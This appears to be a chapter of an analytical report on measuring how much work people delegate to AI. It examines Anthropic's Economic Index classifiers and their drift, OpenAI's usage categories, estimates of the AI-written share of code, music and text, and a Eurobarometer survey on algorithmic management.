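One question is which task in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, the conversation most resembles. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the paper behind the first report. The imaginary lender's letters would probably match the task of composing letters in reply to correspondence about credit information and other matters. In the February 2026 sample from the United Arab Emirates, 15 conversations matched that task, just enough for Anthropic to publish the number.

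Matching a conversation to an occupational task doesn't identify the user's occupation. A student's request for homework help, for example, can be counted as teaching. Managers made up 23% of respondents to a 2026 survey of Claude users, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers mostly ask for help with other tasks.

### Automation and augmentation

The model also assigns each conversation to one of five types, or to none. Anthropic groups two types as automation, where the user hands a task to the AI, and three as augmentation, where the user works on the task with the AI.

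| Type | What a loan officer might do | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Ask for a refusal letter and take the result | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Ask for the letter, then tell Claude what to fix | Automation |
| Task iteration | Work through several drafts together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Ask what a refusal letter has to contain | Augmentation |
| Validation | Write the letter and ask Claude to check it | Augmentation |

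Feedback loops are hard to distinguish from task iteration. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which could easily be classified as task iteration. In the Emirates sample, 32.6% of conversations were directive and 9.3% were feedback loops. Anthropic counts both as automation, so the automation share was 41.9%. If it had counted feedback loops as augmentation, the automation share would have been 32.6%.

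The "learning" category includes any request for information, even those that people wouldn't usually call learning. Someone who only wants last night's football score, for example, probably counts as augmented.

"Automation" and "augmentation" also mean something different in these logs than in the Census Bureau's survey, where two-thirds of firms said that AI only augmented their workers' tasks. A firm whose staff send Claude hundreds of one-line requests a day could truthfully give that answer, even though most of its conversations would count as automation in the logs.

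### Autonomy and the other measures of January 2026

Anthropic (2026) added nine new classifiers in *Economic primitives*, its report on the November 2025 sample. They cover:

- how complex the task is, including how long a person would need with and without AI
- how much education it takes to understand the request and the reply, and whether the user could have done the task alone
- whether the purpose is work, coursework or personal
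- how much autonomy the user gives Claude, from 1 to 5
- whether Claude succeeded

Autonomy here means how much Claude decides for itself. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is high in automation because the user hands over the whole job, but low in autonomy because there is little to decide. Whether people delegated more through the API or in chat depends on which measure is used. About three-quarters of API records were automated in November 2025, compared with 45% of chat conversations, but chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average.

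Neither measure shows whether the AI's answer takes effect without a person's approval. Both measures, like the bill for tokens, could be the same in the lender's third year, when an officer signs off on the AI's answers, as in its fourth, when nobody does.

Anthropic tested the chat classifiers against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of conversations whose users had sent feedback, which gave staff permission to read them. It tested the API classifiers on internal and invented examples. It dropped classifiers that did poorly and claims only "directional accuracy" for the rest, meaning that a higher score should usually reflect more of the thing measured. That standard is reasonable for comparing poetry with debugging, where the differences are large, but less reassuring for a change over time such as the rise in average autonomy from 3.38 in November to 3.41 in February. With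 a million conversations, even a difference that small is statistically significant, but the significance test only rules out chance in the sampling.

The time estimates may be more useful for a long series, because hours have no ceiling. Claude estimated that the average task on Claude.ai would take a person 3.1 hours alone and 15 minutes with AI. Multiplying the difference by the number of conversations would give a running total of human work avoided, but the total would be too high, because Claude judged that only 67% of the tasks succeeded and many users would never have spent three hours on them without AI. The calculation also requires the number of conversations, which a fixed sample of a million doesn't provide.

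### The automation share since 2025

The table gives the share of conversations or API records that Anthropic classified as automation. Sonnet and Opus are types of Claude model.

| Sample | Chat | API | Changes in method, product or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | 41% | – | Classifier older than Sonnet 3.7 |
| Feb–Mar 2025 | under 50% | – | Classifier: Sonnet 3.7 |
| 4–11 Aug 2025 | 49% | 77% | Classifier: Sonnet 4. Web search and research features added since March. API sample begins, drawn from customers with about half of API use |
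| 13–20 Nov 2025 | 45% | about 75% | Classifier: Sonnet 4.5. Sample now described as including the Max plan. New memory and file features |
| 5–12 Feb 2026 | 44% | sharply lower | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 released. Newer O*NET codes. More casual users. More API traffic from Claude Code, the programming agent |
| Spring 2026 | no overall figure | no overall figure | Continuous sampling. Results for chat include Cowork, a product for longer tasks |

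The February chat figure and the note on O*NET codes come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's March report, *Learning curves* (2026). *Learning curves* describes the fall in API automation only as sharp and gives the numbers in a chart.

Anthropic has published two versions of the first value. At launch, it reported 43% automation and 57% augmentation, but its later reports give 41% and 56% for the same sample. The later figures leave 3% for conversations that fit neither group. Excluding those conversations would raise the automation share to 42%, and rounding could explain the remaining one-point difference from the original 43%.

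### Behaviour or method?

With a million conversations, the margin of error from random sampling is only about a tenth of a percentage point. The classifier affects the results much more.

When Appel and colleagues used the older Sonnet 3.7 to relabel the August 2025 conversations, the automation share was 45% instead of the published 49%. This halves the rise since January, from eight percentage points to four. They still found a significant rise in directive conversations across a wide range of occupations, so some of the change in behaviour was probably real.

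The fall in November is harder to interpret, because automation dropped four points just as Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier. Anthropic says such replacements tend to have modest effects, but in August the choice of model also made a difference of four points. Anthropic also points out that the shift was broad-based. This is good evidence that a change in the mix of tasks didn't cause it, but it isn't good evidence that users changed their behavior, since a stricter classifier would also lower the share in every occupation.

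A little arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. The share that a classifier reports is

observed share = p × c + (1 − p) × f

where p is the true share of automated conversations, c the fraction of those that the classifier catches, and f the fraction of other conversations that it wrongly labels as automated. Suppose the true share is 45%. A classifier that catches 90% and mislabels 10% reports 46%. A replacement that catches 95% and mislabels 15% reports 51%. The new model is better at recognizing automation and worse at recognizing everything else, and the series rises by five points although nobody has changed what they do.

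When NOAA replaces an analyser, it runs the same cylinders of air through the old and new ones. Relabelling the August data was a similar calibration. Anthropic could relabel earlier data whenever it changes classifiers, or keep a few thousand conversations from consenting users and have each new classifier label them. It would need to add newer kinds of use to this reference set, because a chat from 2025 is a poor test of how well a classifier labels an agent's overnight work.

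### Why the chat share did not simply rise

Anthropic suggests that new features in autumn 2025, such as memory and file creation, encouraged people to collaborate with Claude rather than hand over more work as it improved. Better models can also make it worthwhile to collaborate on long projects that users wouldn't have attempted before.

Another explanation is that the people who delegate most have moved to other products. Coding fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, and Anthropic reports that coding has continued to move to the API, chiefly through Claude Code. The change in task mix alone can't explain much. Even if coding conversations were 20 points more automated than the rest, a six-point fall in their share would lower the overall automated share by only 1.2 points. The effect would be larger if the programmers who delegate whole jobs left and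 those who want explanations stayed on Claude.ai.

Such a move can lower the automated share in both series while delegation grows. Suppose there are 100 chat conversations, 45% of them automated, and 100 API records, 75% of them automated. The combined share is 60%. If API use then triples while the two shares fall to 44% and 70%, the combined share rises to 63.5%, and the number of automated exchanges more than doubles, from 120 to 254. Anthropic's samples can't show these increases because Anthropic draws a million records from each product, regardless of how much its use has grown.

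The mix of users also changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that people who joined at least six months earlier are 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to simply give Claude an instruction. Anthropic had guessed in 2025 that experienced users would automate more, but the data showed the opposite. An influx of beginners should therefore raise the automation share. According to PPC Land, Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising brought in many first-time users during the February 2026 sample. The automation share still fell by a percentage point. Simple factual questions also became more common, and since many of them presumably count as learning rather than automation, they may have outweighed the newcomers' instructions.

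The API share also depends on how software divides work into requests. Each record is a single request and reply, and nothing in the data links one request to the next, so a programmer's long session with an agent appears as many separate records. If 900 records are one-off letter requests and 300 come from a coding agent whose records the classifier labels as task iteration, the automation share is 75%. If an update makes the agent split the same job into 600 requests, the share drops to 60%, though people have delegated just as much as before. Claude Code splits work into many small requests, and it was a growing part of API traffic when the share fell in February. That doesn't prove Claude Code caused the fall, but the fall isn't good evidence that API customers had suddenly started collaborating.

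### The changes of June 2026

One-week samples reflect whatever is happening that week. Coursework fell from 19% of chat conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, and the drop was 12 points in countries where most students were on holiday but only five where they weren't. For its June report, Anthropic switched to sampling conversations every day, which lets it track usage by the hour and should make the results depend less on any single week. In the new data, personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions on 14 April ran at eight times their May average.

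Another new classifier labels what each conversation produces. It found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Counting documents or apps might stay useful for longer than counting conversations, since people will probably still want documents after chat interfaces are gone.

The labels also allow a comparison between products for the same kind of output. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on the five-point autonomy scale than chat and Cowork sessions. Anthropic attributes about a third of the gap to a different mix of outputs and the rest to people delegating more of the same tasks. For example, the median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in chat or Cowork and one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users also choose the most capable models far more often, but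 the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that ran on Sonnet.

This is the best evidence in the Index that the product people use affects how much they delegate, though people who want to delegate more may choose Claude Code. Either way, a series that covers only chat would not capture the difference between products. The main text of the June report gives no overall automation share, so the series that began in 2025 has no obvious next value.

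### What heavy delegators report

In April 2026 Anthropic also began surveying a random sample of Claude users. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's sessions, excluding anyone with fewer than five. Unlike the surveys of workers, this one doesn't depend on people remembering how they used AI.

Users with a higher share of automated sessions said AI could already do more of their work. They were also more optimistic about its effect over the next year on all six aspects of work in the survey: pay, job security, the chance of finding a new job, meaning, human contact and their own autonomy. They more often said AI made their skills more valuable, and were about as likely as other users to say they were learning more.

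These results are some evidence against the idea that people who delegate feel they are losing control. But they are expectations reported by people who have chosen to keep using the product, and enthusiasts may delegate more. Anthropic's results barely changed when it adjusted for how long people had used Claude, but that is only a rough proxy for enthusiasm. Anthropic also acknowledges that people's skills can erode while they report learning. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is about people's collective influence, which a survey of individual careers wouldn't capture even if every respondent were right about their own prospects.

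The respondents are also unusual. About 30% work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and 12% are women. *Snippets from the Anthropic Economic Index June 2026 report*, a forum post, objects that the survey "doesn't seem representative of the population at all", and Anthropic agrees. Some findings therefore can't be generalized to workers as a whole, such as the finding that over a third of respondents expect AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year. Comparisons between heavier and lighter delegators are less affected.

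The survey also shows how a change in the mix of users could shift the main series. The automated share of women's sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men's, after allowing for occupation. If women went from 12% to half of users and nobody changed their habits, the overall automation share would fall by almost three points.

### OpenAI's categories

OpenAI has studied ChatGPT in a similar way but with different labels. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham, David Deming of the Real-Time Population Survey and colleagues had models classify messages without people reading them. The labels were asking (seeking information or advice), doing (requesting an output such as a text or a program) and expressing (everything else). About 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Among work-related messages, doing made up 56%.

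OpenAI's 40% and Anthropic's 45% aren't directly comparable. OpenAI labels each message, so a conversation with 13 user messages counts 13 times, while Anthropic labels each conversation once. Their categories also don't line up. If an officer redrafts a letter with the AI, OpenAI would label every message "doing", while Anthropic would label the whole conversation "task iteration", which it counts as augmentation.

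Both companies nevertheless found that delegation did not simply replace other uses of chat. Asking grew faster than doing in the year to mid-2025. Personal use also grew faster than work use and made up more than 70% of messages by the end of the period, so the two trends may be connected.

OpenAI's scheme has one advantage for studying influence, because it separates out requests for information and advice, which make up nearly half of all messages. If people reliably follow the advice, the AI gains influence over their decisions without taking over any of their tasks. Under Anthropic's scheme, many of these requests would count as learning, which is classed as augmentation. Neither scheme records whether people acted on the replies. The ChatGPT study covered only consumer plans, so it also leaves out the business customers whose use OpenAI has since described as shifting towards agents.

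### What the logs leave out

Anthropic says that the Index reflects Claude usage, not the whole labour market. The Index also omits some Claude usage. The chat samples cover the Free, Pro and Max plans but not those sold to companies, and the API samples exclude customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. If a large bank moved its traffic from Anthropic's API to Amazon's, the API share could change suddenly even though the bank was using Claude in the same way.

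Only 45% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 were for work, so the automation share combines work tasks with personal ones such as recipes and fan fiction. To track how much work people delegate to AI, a series would need the automation share among work conversations alone.

The logs also don't show what users do after a conversation ends. One officer may ask for a letter in a single prompt and then rewrite most of it in a word processor. Another may revise a letter with Claude over ten prompts and send the result without reading it properly. The Index would classify the first as automation and the second as augmentation, which is arguably the wrong way round. The problem is worse for longer tasks, because more of the checking can happen in files and meetings that Anthropic never sees. Anthropic also says that AI systems may increasingly interact with each other, perhaps in ways that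 simple classifiers can't capture.

Anthropic decides what to publish, and it has a commercial interest in how the results look. A high augmentation share reassures workers and regulators, while a high automation share may appeal to companies that want to cut costs. There is no sign that Anthropic has distorted the figures, and it published the August 2025 result in which automation overtook augmentation. But it can change the questions or stop the reports whenever it likes, and a national statistical office usually has less freedom to do either.

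### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has responded to these concerns mainly by being open. It publishes the data and its classifier prompts under open licences, and discloses most of the changes listed above in footnotes. R-universe's *Access the 'Anthropic Economic Index' Dataset* describes a free software package that downloads and compares the releases. Economists outside the company have used the automation and augmentation labels to study employment.

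The data consist of totals, so outsiders can regroup the labels but not correct them. For small countries, they sometimes can't regroup them either. The February 2026 sample has 74 conversations from Andorra. Of these, 15 were directive and 16 have no published type, probably because the groups were too small to disclose, so Andorra's automation share could be anywhere from 20% to 42%.

In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude usage and gave them aggregate results from its analysis tool. The groups could choose their questions, but they still relied on Anthropic's sample and classifiers.

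Classifier drift is the one problem that outsiders could investigate without Anthropic's permission. OpenAI's team tested its classifiers by comparing their labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anyone could run Anthropic's published prompts on the same collection with each Claude model still available, and measure how much the automation share changes from model to model. The result wouldn't apply exactly to Claude's users, but it would give a rough idea of how much of a four-point change could come from switching models. Someone would have to run this test before Anthropic retires the older models.

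## The share of code and other output made by AI

Conversation logs don't show whether people used what the AI wrote. Finished work is a better guide to what they kept, and software has the best records of it because programmers store every version of their code, along with who changed it and when. Researchers can look for signs of AI in published code, companies can log whether a person or an AI wrote each piece, and executives can announce a figure for their own firm. The resulting figures for 2026 alone range from 17% to more than 90%, largely because they measure different things.

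Suppose the imaginary lender's programmers accept ten changes to its software in a week. An AI agent wrote two of them, each 400 lines long. People wrote the other eight, each 25 lines long, and let an autocomplete tool fill in a fifth of those lines. All ten changes belong to one project, which a person planned and led.

| What one counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 840 of 1,000 | 84% |
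| Changes written mostly by AI | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Changes containing any AI code | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Projects led by AI | 0 of 1 | 0% |

### Detecting AI code from outside

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) published the best-known outside estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* They searched for AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code that each do one job) in over 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers. The code was all in the programming language Python and came from public projects on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code.

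A classifier needs examples of known origin to learn to recognize AI code. Daniotti and colleagues collected 4,000 functions written by people, including some from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. They then had one language model describe each function in English and a second write a new function from that description. Because both versions do the same job, the classifier has to learn differences in style rather than subject. Given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, it rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

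It still makes mistakes, so the share of functions it flags needs correcting. The correction turns round the formula for observed shares in conversation logs:

true share = (observed share − f) / (c − f)

If the classifier catches 90% of AI-written functions (c), wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones (f) and flags 33.2% of all functions, the true share written by AI is (33.2 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 29%.

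That is also the actual estimate for developers in the United States at the end of 2024, up from about 5% in 2022. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, gives 24% for France, 23% for Germany, 20% for India, 15% for Russia and 12% for China. Small gaps between countries mean little, because the researchers analysed every American developer they could locate but only a random sample of 2,000 programmers a year in each of the other countries. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Germany was slightly ahead of France.

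The American lead over China is much too large to be chance, plausibly because governments and AI companies have blocked access to leading models in China. But many Chinese programmers also use a rival website, Gitee, which the study didn't cover and where AI use could be higher or lower.

Daniotti and colleagues also compared the same developers' output at times when they used more and less AI. At the American level of use, AI raised quarterly commits (saved sets of changes) by an estimated 3.6%, up from 2.4% in the first version of the paper. Only experienced developers gained, although the less experienced used AI for more of their code (37% compared with 27%). Comparing developers with themselves rules out the possibility that keen AI users were simply more productive already, but a demanding new project could still lead someone both to use more AI and to write more code.

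### What outsiders have measured since

Repeating the study every year would be harder than it sounds because its AI examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, OpenAI models that are now long out of date. Suppose that AI wrote 60% of functions in 2026, but that code from newer models looked more human and the classifier detected only 60% of it instead of 90%. The classifier would flag 40% of all functions, and the old correction would adjust that to 37.5%, so the series would miss most of the growth. The estimate could also be too high if programmers pick up habits from the AI code they read.

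Other detectors have wrongly flagged old code as AI-written. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) applied detectors to the history of well-known projects. They flagged 82% of the code Go-github had in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 70% of its code in 2025. Nearly all the 2021 detections must have been false alarms, and the flagged share fell as programmers took up AI. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) concludes that no widely accepted, high-precision tool exists for detecting AI code at large scale.

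The estimates by Daniotti and colleagues start near zero in 2020 and rise sharply after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. False positives alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which makes the estimates more credible. But the pattern supports the classifier only for the models of those years.

Newer studies instead look for the signatures that many coding agents leave in a commit, where they may be named as the author or in the attached message. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) combined several kinds of signature and found about 850,000 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code up to autumn 2025. Searching only for Claude Code's account name would have found about 28,000. In a subset of projects, the share of non-bot commits attributed to AI rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

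The most recent figure is for pull requests, which are changes proposed for a project to accept. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds traces of AI agents in 17.2% of those submitted to a sample of open-source projects in the second quarter of 2026. This count misses code that someone copied from a chatbot or accepted from an autocomplete tool, which leaves no such traces. It also misses agents' work when developers delete the traces or switch them off. Daniotti and colleagues tried to detect copied and autocompleted code too, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI use has fallen from 29%.

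Counts of the signatures that coding agents leave by default give a minimum for agent use. They produce far fewer false positives than a style classifier, and outsiders can repeat them, but figures would stop being comparable over time whenever a popular agent changed its default message. Agent use has almost certainly grown. By Anthropic's count, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

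### Recording authorship as the code is written

A company can measure the AI share of its code without having to detect it afterward if it keeps a provenance record, made as the code is written, of which parts came from a person and which from AI. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, published in August, used such records from a company with billions of daily users. The paper focuses on C++, but it also reports the AI share across all major languages, which rose from 28.99% in April 2025 to 68.62% in March 2026.

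The paper doesn't name the company, because its authors anonymized it for peer review. The company is almost certainly Google, since the title page lists Google as the authors' affiliation and the shared software libraries the paper mentions are Google's.

The company's programming tools record which feature produced each byte, roughly one character of code. If a programmer types half a line and AI completes the rest, the line counts as half AI-written. The records track those bytes through later edits to the version the programmer submits, so AI text deleted along the way doesn't count. This gives much more detail than recording only whether AI helped with a change.

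The share leaves out several kinds of code:

- files that ordinary software generates automatically
- code from outside suppliers
- parts of the codebase that bypass the company's standard process
- bytes whose origin the tools didn't record

Leaving out automatic files makes sense, since neither a person nor an AI model wrote them. Leaving out unrecorded bytes could distort the result. Suppose the records covered 80% of the submitted bytes. The true AI share in March 2026 would then be between 55%, if people had typed all the rest, and 75%, if AI had written it all. A growing or shrinking unrecorded part could also create a false trend, but it would have to be implausibly large to explain a rise of 40 points in a year.

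The measured share also depends on the unit used, even within one company. In C++, AI wrote 62.80% of the bytes at the end of the period, while 59.69% of changes were majority AI-written. The gap could easily have been wider, because the median AI-written change touches 89 lines, compared with 33 for changes that people wrote.

The larger problem for measuring delegation is that the share combines autocomplete with agents. An AI share of 70% could come from a programmer who accepts a suggested ending for every line but still decides what each line should do, or from one who asks an agent for an entire feature and may decide very little. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of tools shifted during the year from models built for quick completions towards agents, so people may have delegated more even where the share stayed the same. The tools already record which feature wrote each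 byte, so publishing separate series for autocomplete and agents would solve much of this problem.

Provenance records are the most reliable of these methods for following one organization over time, because they don't depend on a classifier that goes out of date. But the company's data are confidential, so nobody outside it can repeat the measurement, and the records begin only in March 2025. Open-source projects could keep similar records if the makers of programming tools agreed on a format, but developers would have to consent to having their typing logged.

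### What companies say about their own code

Google's public statements fit the provenance study's records fairly well, which suggests that the statements weren't mere boasting. TechSpot reports that the company put the AI share of its code at 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and later 75%. Google doesn't publish its method, so these figures could exclude different code than the study does.

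Anthropic's statements are harder to combine into a single series. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in September 2025 that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90 percent" of the code. A year later, the company said in its IPO prospectus that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. If the 2025 share was 90%, the top of Amodei's range, it hardly changed during a year in which the models improved greatly.

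Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production in May, meaning code that became part of the software the company runs. A footnote explains that the 90% Anthropic's leaders had mentioned also included scripts and experimental code. AI is likely to write a larger share of such code, which includes scripts that programmers use to test an idea and then delete. Plotting the published figures in order would therefore show a dip in the spring of 2026 that probably never happened.

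The prospectus is unclear about which definition to use, and Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company doesn't specify what counts as a contribution. The share has risen by about ten percentage points since May if only merged code counts, but it may not have risen at all if scripts are included.

Definitions aside, a share above 90% can't rise much further. Almost everything that could still change at Anthropic, such as how much of the code people understand or who decides what to build, would leave the share the same.

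### When people may be writing more code too

A rising AI share seems to imply that people write less. It needn't, because the total can grow. If AI wrote almost nothing at the start,

code not written by AI, compared with before = growth in all code × (1 − AI share)

According to Anthropic's prospectus, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If people write a tenth of that code, they are writing 45 × 0.1 = 4.5 times as much as before, even though AI's share has risen from the low single digits to 90%. The table applies the same formula to two earlier cases.

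| | All code, compared with before | AI share | Code not written by AI, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Python developers, end of 2024 | 1.036 times | 29% | 0.74 times |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 80% | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 45 times | 90% | 4.5 times |

The first row has the lowest AI share, but it is the only row in which people write less than before. At Anthropic, AI would have to write more than 97.8% (1 − 1/45) of the code before people wrote less than they did in 2024.

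These calculations are rough. The first row combines a share of functions with growth in commits. The last row assumes that Anthropic's two figures count the same code, which the company hasn't confirmed. If the 45-fold growth includes experimental scripts and the 90% covers only merged code, multiplying them is meaningless.

People probably didn't write much of the tenth of Anthropic's code that isn't attributed to Claude. If they had written all of it, the company's engineers would be typing 4.5 times as much code as they did in 2024, which is hard to believe. *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who had written none for about five months. Anthropic says that the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include automatically generated code, and that its method of attribution has gaps, so some of them may be Claude's. The published percentages would be the same even if people there were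 writing far less code than before.

A company could answer the question by publishing the amount of code its people type, rather than the share. Google's provenance records must already contain this number. The amount has no ceiling and doesn't depend on how much extra code AI produces. But it would also fall if the company employed fewer programmers, so the company would need to publish its number of staff too.

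AI is often used for extra work, which raises its share of output without taking tasks from anyone. In an earlier survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This included building convenient tools and exploring ideas too minor to justify the time. The same may be happening on GitHub. According to *When AI builds itself*, the site recorded about a billion commits in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026. If AI made all of the additional 13 billion, the share from other sources would fall to 7%, even though people were making as many commits as before.

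The amount of code also doesn't indicate how much work gets done. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. Its engineers were then contributing dozens of times as much code as in 2024. The gap probably exists partly because some of the code has little value, and partly because writing code faster doesn't speed up other parts of research, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

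### How much research Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) adds that Claude took part in more than 90% of that work. The share Claude led is closer to a measure of who decided what the code should do, which none of the figures above shows.

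Press reports overstated how independently Claude worked. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) said that Claude did 26% of the tasks by itself. In Anthropic's estimate, people still supervised the work that Claude led.

The 26% figure is more useful for studying delegation than the 90% figure for code, because leading a piece of research involves choosing what to try next. It also has plenty of room to rise. But it depends heavily on how Anthropic distinguishes leading from helping. Suppose Claude handled 60% of the choices in most projects in February and 75% in August, and that "leading" begins at 70%. The share of projects it led would rise from almost nothing to a majority, even though each project had changed fairly modestly. Publishing the average level of autonomy alongside the share would show whether something like this had happened.

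Claude models also did the rating, so switching to a newer model could shift the estimate, as with the conversation logs. That could account for a few percentage points, but probably not for a rise from under 1% to 26%. A model may also be unable to determine from the records who was leading, which is a larger source of uncertainty. If a researcher decides a project's direction in an unrecorded conversation and then has Claude write every plan and report, a rating based on those documents would overstate Claude's role.

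The share of output made by AI can differ greatly from the share of work people hand over to it. In the staff survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude, although they used it constantly. The survey is older than the 26% estimate and used a stricter standard, counting only work that needed no checking.

### Music, and how much people use the output

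In music, as in code, AI's share depends on what is counted, but music has better data on how much of the output is used. The streaming service Deezer says it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). On peak days these tracks make up more than half of all uploads, but they account for only 1–3% of streams.

Both shares are correct, but they measure different things. The share of uploads reflects how easy it has become to make a track. Musicians could still be uploading as much as they ever did, just as Anthropic's engineers could still be writing as much code. The share of streams is closer to the metric that Kulveit and colleagues propose, AI's share of widely consumed content, because it weights each song by its number of plays.

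Even the share of streams probably overstates how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because someone used bots to play them and collect the royalties. If that is still true, real listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams. On the other hand, Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations. A service that promoted them might have a much higher share with the same uploads and listeners, so the figure partly reflects Deezer's policy.

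For code, the nearest equivalent to a stream is a function running. Tran and colleagues already match individual functions to the computing time they use, so Google could calculate the share of its computing time that goes to AI-written functions. This measure would give little weight to a script that someone runs once and deletes. It would also rise later than AI's share of new code, because companies keep running old code for decades. Suppose the lender has a million lines of human-written code, AI writes all the new code at 100,000 lines a year, and nobody deletes anything. AI's share of new code is 100% from the first year, but its share of all the lender's code takes ten years to reach 50%.

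### Written text

Ordinary writing has no version history like that of code, so researchers have to infer AI's share from the words. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for texts from January 2022 to September 2024 in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. They compare how often each word appears in a whole collection with its frequency in known human and AI writing, and calculate which mixture of the two fits best. They don't try to judge any single text. If a word is five times as common in AI writing as in human writing, and twice as common in the collection as in human writing, that word alone would suggest that a quarter of the collection's text came from AI.

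The share of text made by AI rose quickly after the release of ChatGPT. By late 2024, it was about 18% in American consumers' complaints about financial companies, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. The collections are large (the complaints alone number 687,241), and other researchers could repeat the measurement on the public ones.

Growth appeared to level off during 2024. Surveys of workers show use rising well after that, so the cause may have been a method that was missing more AI text, not a limit on what people wanted AI to write. Newer models write differently, and people start to delete the words that AI is known to overuse. Either would lower the estimate without any change in how much AI writes. A complaint written entirely by AI can also have the same word frequencies as one that AI only polished.

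AI-written output, such as the complaints, can give people more influence. If the imaginary lender wrongly refuses a loan, an applicant who struggles with formal English can now use AI to write a clear, well-argued objection within minutes. The objection adds to AI's share of the text and makes the applicant more likely to get the decision changed.

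## Evidence on who makes the decisions

Whether the applicant's objection succeeds depends on who decides at the lender, and counting AI-written text cannot show that. Evidence on decisions is much scarcer than evidence on tasks. It comes from surveys, AI product logs, official records, and experiments that test whether people notice bad advice.

### What the Eurobarometer's 2% counts

In October 2026 the European Commission published a Eurobarometer survey on AI and algorithmic management in small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies. Algorithmic management means using software, with or without AI, to organize staff or to support decisions about tasks, schedules, performance and staffing. It includes software that only makes recommendations. According to EUbusiness's *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% of the companies use AI or algorithmic management and another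 21% plan to.

According to Europe-Data.com's *Close to two thirds of European SMEs already use or plan to use AI* (2026), the survey also found that AI helps with decisions at 61% of the companies that use it. These companies make up roughly a quarter of all those surveyed (61% of 42%).

The most interesting figure for delegation is reported inconsistently. EUbusiness reports that 90% of companies say people make the decisions, while 2% "of decisions" are fully automated. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives 2% of decisions in the article but 2% of companies in the summary above it. The 2% is almost certainly a share of companies, because the survey questioned companies, few of which could say how many decisions they make, and the 90% in the same sentence is also a share of companies.

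The share of decisions made by software could be very different from the share of companies that fully automate their decisions. Suppose that 2 companies in 100 do so and make 10,000 decisions a month each, while the other 98 make 100 each. Software then makes 20,000 of the 29,800 decisions, or 67%. Companies have most to gain from automating decisions they make very often, so the share of decisions is probably well above 2%, though nobody can calculate it from this survey.

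The imaginary lender would also struggle to answer the question. In year four its software decides 700 loans and its officers decide 300, so neither "people decide" nor "fully automated" is right. In year three it could truthfully answer that people decide, even if they sign everything the software recommends. The survey also leaves out large companies and governments, which make many routine decisions.

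About half of the companies (49%) don't trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that 36% of the companies using these systems already monitor performance with them. That is only about 15% of all the companies, so there may be no overlap between the companies that monitor staff this way and those that distrust the systems.

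### Asking the people on the receiving end

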